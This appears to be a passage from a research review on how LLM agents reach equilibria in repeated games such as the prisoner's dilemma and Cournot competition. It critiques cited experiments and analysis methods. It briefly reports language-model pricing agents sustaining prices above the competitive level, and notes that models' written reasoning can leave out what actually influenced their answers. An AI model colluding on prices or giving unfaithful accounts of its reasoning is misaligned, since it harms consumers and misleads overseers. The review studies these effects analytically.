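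Kang compared three procedures. In the first, the model chose an action directly, with its reasoning switched off. In the second, it predicted the opponent's next move and then replied to it. The third was posterior sampling with simulated plans. The table gives the share of rounds 190 to 200 that fitted an equilibrium, as a range over the five games:

| | Choose directly | Predict, then act | Sample, then plan |
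|---|---|---|---|
| **Any equilibrium, payoffs known** | 0% in the seller's game, 100% in the rest | 100% | 100% |
| **Cooperative target, payoffs known** | 0% | 0% | 99.5–100% |
| **Any equilibrium, payoffs unknown** | 69–100% | 60–100% | 90–100% |
| **Cooperative target, payoffs unknown** | 0–10% | 0–15% | 73–79% |

The "any equilibrium" test is easy to pass in self-play. Mutual cooperation and mutual defection both pass in the prisoner's dilemma, and both ways of coordinating pass in the battle of the sexes. Two copies that always match each other's action would score 100% in both games, whatever they believed about each other.

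The target is harder to reach because cooperation there depends on what would happen after a deviation. Kang proves that agents who look only one move ahead can learn an equilibrium of the single round, but this result doesn't extend to equilibria that rely on later rewards and punishments. The zeros in the second row are consistent with this. But the prompt described the target strategies and told each agent to expect its opponent to follow them. The experiment therefore shows that the third procedure can carry out a cooperative plan when both sides already expect it, as Kang acknowledges. It doesn't show that agents would form this expectation by themselves.

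The two players also had the same model, prompt and procedure, which makes it much easier for each to have the other's strategy on its list. An agent from another developer might make a move that no strategy on the list allows. If the listed strategies are deterministic, as in the lists for which Kang verifies the learning condition, that move rules out every hypothesis and Bayes' rule can't be applied. The model still has to name a strategy, and its choice depends on how it revises beliefs after a surprise.

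### Fitting an update rule to what models write and do

Yao, Chen and Zhang (2026), in *Competition and Cooperation of LLM Agents in Games*, try to write the rule down. They had copies of Gemini Pro play two repeated games. In one, agents bid for a resource and receive shares in proportion to their bids. The other is a Cournot game, in which firms choose quantities and each unit becomes less profitable as total output rises. With two firms, firm 1 earns

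x₁(15 − x₁ − x₂)

In the Nash equilibrium of a single round both produce 5 and earn 25. If both produced 3.75, they would earn about 28.

Yao and colleagues describe each agent as maximising its own payoff, plus θ times its estimate of the other's payoff, minus (γ/2)(x₁ − x₂)². The weight θ represents trust, and γ a dislike of unequal quantities, which can lead the agent to punish. After each round the weights change as follows:

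θ becomes max(ε, I) × (rounds left / total rounds) × exp(−λE)

γ becomes max(0, ργ + E − αA)

Here E is the amount by which the opponent exceeded the cooperative quantity, and A is the amount by which it fell short. I is 1 if the agent sees individual actions and 0 if it sees only the total, and ε, λ, ρ and α are constants. γ drops to zero in the last round or if matching the opponent would cost too much. Yao and colleagues derived these equations by reading the agents' written reasoning and fitting the paths of play.

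An agent's trust, θ, is estimated as the value that would make its choice optimal. For agent 1, when γ is zero, this is (15 − 2x₁ − x₂)/x₂, where x₁ and x₂ are the two agents' quantities. In round 2, agent 1 cut its quantity to 4 while agent 2 was at 5, which gives θ = 0.40. By round 5 both were at 3.75, which gives θ = 1.0.

Yao and colleagues report no measure of error and no test on games they hadn't used for fitting, so it is unclear how well the equations predict. Some of their estimates are also inconsistent with the equations. The factor for remaining rounds keeps θ below 1 after the first round, but they estimate exactly 1.0 for round 5. If the game lasted ten rounds, as their resource game did, θ could be at most 0.2 in round 9, but they estimate 0.6.

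The estimates are also not unique. When the experimenters made the opponent raise its quantity to 5.625, agent 1 answered with 5. Yao and colleagues assume that trust had fallen to 0 and obtain a γ of 1, but a θ of 0.1 with a γ of 1.9 explains the same choice. Inferring the weights also requires an assumption about what agent 1 expected, because one quantity isn't enough to identify both. The opponent then cut its quantity to 2.5, and agent 1 went back to 3.75. The reported weights, θ = 1 and γ = 0, make that choice optimal if agent 1 expected the opponent to return to 3.75, but not if it expected another 2.5.

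The written reasoning is not reliable enough to settle such questions, because models often leave out things that influenced their answers. Here it may also repeat the instructions. The cooperative prompt that Yao and colleagues print for the resource game tells the agent to signal with a low bid, match a low bid and punish exploitation, so one would expect the agent's reasoning to mention reciprocity. It is safer to use stated reasoning to suggest a rule, and then test that rule by making the opponent deviate in new ways. The forced deviation above is such a test, because it shows how the agent reacts regardless of what it writes.

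Even a well-tested revision rule would apply only to the prompt it was tested with. When Yao and colleagues told agents to consider only the current round, the agents converged to the Nash equilibrium. When told to maximise their total over several rounds, the agents changed their actions very slowly, and when the prompt gave no horizon, their play became unstable.

### Different models, and models told whom they face

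Lekeas and Stamatopoulos (2026) give the clearest comparison of self-play with mixed pairs in *How a Cooperative-Override Circuit Suppresses Nash Play in Large Language Models*. They had four older open models, Llama-3 with 8 or 70 billion parameters and Qwen2.5 with 32 or 72 billion, play 50 rounds of the prisoner's dilemma. When the models answered without written reasoning, the three larger ones cooperated in every round against their own copies, while the small Llama almost always defected. Any two different larger models also cooperated throughout. But every pair that included the small Llama settled into mutual defection, which reduced a larger model's payoff from 3 per round in self-play to about 1.

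Self-play could not have revealed that the larger models punish defection. Two copies of a larger model never defect, so their response to a defection is off-path and never observed, and their record is the same as if they cooperated unconditionally. The larger models' punishment became visible when they played the small Llama, which did defect.

In *Chicken*, each player prefers to dare while the other gives way, and both do worst if both dare. Mammadli, Woisetschläger and colleagues (2026), in *Choosing LLMs for Strategic Agent Interactions*, paired ten open models in this and four other games. The 8-billion-parameter version of IBM's Granite dared 96% of the time, while the versions with 3 and 30 billion parameters never did. Two copies of the 8-billion version would therefore both dare in about 92% of games (0.96²), but against either of the other versions, it would nearly always dare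 while its opponent gave way. An analyst would not have expected this from the model's family or size.

Hidden-role games also show large gaps. In Werewolf, GPT-5-mini's werewolves won 89% of games against other models but only 37% in self-play, according to *SocialGym* (2026). This difference may reflect the villagers' skill more than how players revise their beliefs.

Mixed teams don't always do worse. In Hanabi, a cooperative card game where players see everyone's cards but their own, *Sparks of Cooperative Reasoning* (2026) reports average self-play scores of 14.9 for Grok 3 Mini and 11.3 for o4-mini. In preliminary results, teams with one Grok 3 Mini player and o4-mini in the other seats scored between those two averages.

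In *CoopEval*, Tewolde, Zhang and colleagues (2026) tested six more recent models in every match-up. All of them defected in the one-round prisoner's dilemma. Repeating a game made cooperation possible, but cooperation declined sharply when co-players varied.

A model's beliefs about its partner's identity can also change its play. *The AI in the Mirror* (2025) told models in a repeated public goods game that they were playing either against themselves or against "another AI agent". Their contributions changed in five or six of nine combinations of prompts, but in the paper's first study the difference never exceeded 4 points. *Do LLMs Beat Nash?* (2026) covers about 53,000 games in which models played copies of themselves. Knowing that they were playing copies helped when both did best by choosing the same action, but it could hurt when they had to choose different ones, because copies that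 reason alike tend to make the same choice.

### Rationalizable sets

An analyst who doesn't know the agents' revision rules can still assume that they choose rationally and expect one another to do the same. If the agents move only once, all at the same time, her predictions under this assumption don't depend on how they revise their beliefs.

Tewolde and colleagues' results support such predictions. In the prisoner's dilemma and a public goods game, defecting earns more whatever the others do. In their trust game, only the second player always earns more by defecting, and the first should defect if she expects him to. In the traveler's dilemma, two players each name a price from $2 to $5, and the lower price earns a bonus at the other player's expense. Repeated elimination leaves only $2, but to reach that price the players need several levels of belief in each other's rationality. All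 six models defected throughout the unmodified games, whoever they played.

In a game with several stages, an analyst who doesn't know how the agents interpret unexpected moves can assume only initial belief in rationality, which ruled out very little in the concert game. To assume strong belief in rationality or belief in future rationality, she would need evidence of how these models interpret such moves, and the experiments so far don't provide it.

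She also has to check that the models respond to the payoffs rather than the wording. Lekeas and Stamatopoulos replaced the labels "Cooperate" and "Defect" with "Circle" and "Square" without changing the payoffs. The three larger models had cooperated 100% of the time in self-play, but with the new labels their average cooperation fell to between 36% and 52%. Rationalizability gives the same prediction under both sets of labels, so testing that prediction under one wording doesn't establish that it will hold under another.

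### Regret-based bounds

If every agent's average regret is close to zero, the analyst can predict a correlated or coarse correlated equilibrium without knowing any agent's revision rule. She can calculate the regrets from the moves and payoffs alone.

Measuring regret can reveal failures that don't show up in action frequencies. In matching pennies, Lekeas and Stamatopoulos found games in which each model played both actions equally often, as in the Nash equilibrium, yet one of them won every round. This happens if both alternate between Heads and Tails in step. With stakes of 1, the loser gets −1 each round but would have averaged 0 by always playing Heads, so its regret is 1 per round.

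An analyst also can't assume that the agents will have low regret. When two larger models cooperated throughout the prisoner's dilemma, each earned 3 per round but could have earned 5 by defecting if the other had continued to cooperate, so each had a regret of 2 per round. An analyst who assumed that regret would vanish would have predicted mutual defection, in which each model earns only 1 per round.

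Low regret in past play doesn't guarantee low regret against the next opponent. A developer can guarantee low regret by letting an algorithm such as regret matching choose the actions, and the language model's own revision rule then no longer matters. Without such an algorithm, the developer has to measure regret again whenever the model, prompt or opponent changes.

### Payoffs measured for each pairing

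*Empirical game-theoretic analysis* uses simulation instead of assumptions about the agents. The analyst lists the agents that people might use, runs every pairing many times, and enters the average payoffs in a table. She then treats the table as a game in which each player chooses an agent, and looks for equilibria and for agents that do badly against the others.

The results for the prisoner's dilemma can illustrate the method. Suppose that against the small Llama a larger model cooperates only in the first of 50 rounds, and both then defect. The larger model averages 49/50 = 0.98 and the small one 54/50 = 1.08. If two small models always defect, the two owners face this game:

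| | Owner 2 uses the large model | Owner 2 uses the small model |
|---|---|---|
| **Owner 1 uses the large model** | 3, 3 | 0.98, 1.08 |
| **Owner 1 uses the small model** | 1.08, 0.98 | 1, 1 |

It is an equilibrium for both owners to use the large model, and also for both to use the small one. The second equilibrium depends on the difference between 1 and 0.98, which an analyst who runs too few simulations could easily miss or reverse. Mammadli and colleagues needed about 150 repetitions before the number of models they could tell apart stopped rising.

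The analyst doesn't have to know the revision rules, because their effects are already in the payoffs. *Algorithmic Collusion at Test Time* (Luo, Schoepflin and Wang, 2026) makes this explicit in a study of pricing by defining a strategy as a starting policy together with a rule for updating it, so sellers choose both. When sellers had equal costs, each type of algorithm tested, including language models, had at least one equilibrium with prices above the competitive level. When costs were unequal, the choice of strategies greatly reduced such collusion among agents that used Q-learning, a standard reinforcement-learning method.

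The table covers only the agents listed in it, and a small change to an agent can make it count as a different one. Luo and colleagues' language models that had seen more collusion before the game were more likely to keep or restore high prices, even after an opponent had exploited them. The same model with a different history therefore needs its own row, as does a model that reasons step by step in writing. Such reasoning moved two copies of the larger Llama from constant cooperation to almost constant defection, which would reduce the 3 in the table to about 1.

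An equilibrium of the table also assumes that the owners know the payoffs. Mammadli and colleagues tested methods that learn during play which model to use. A simple method that tracked each model's results did best, but it still earned less than the best single model. Versions designed for changing opponents did no better.

### A single equilibrium

To predict a particular equilibrium, the analyst has to know that the agents' forecasts will become accurate and that the agents will act on them. She also needs to know their initial beliefs and how strongly they react to evidence, as the mixed pair in the stag hunt showed.

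Kang's theorem implies only that play will approach some equilibrium, not which one. In a repeated prisoner's dilemma with patient players, permanent defection is an equilibrium and so is cooperation backed by punishment. With Kang's payoffs, players get 0 per round from defection and 3 from cooperation. Kang's agents reached the cooperative equilibrium because both were prompted to expect it. If only one agent received that prompt, neither the theorem nor the experiments would support a prediction of cooperation.

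Without such help, models may not reach an equilibrium. Lekeas and Stamatopoulos generated 48 small games with random payoffs and neutral labels and had each model play against a copy of itself. Play came close to an equilibrium in 42% of the games for the larger Qwen, 17% for the smaller Qwen, 8% for the small Llama and none for the large Llama.

Mixed pairs coordinated in the battle of the sexes, where player A prefers opera and player B prefers football. In eleven of the twelve pairings, both models chose opera in most or all rounds, whichever model was player A. An analyst could have predicted this without knowing the models' beliefs. But opera was also the first option in the prompt, so the models may have been choosing the first option rather than following player A's preference. If so, listing football first would reverse the prediction.
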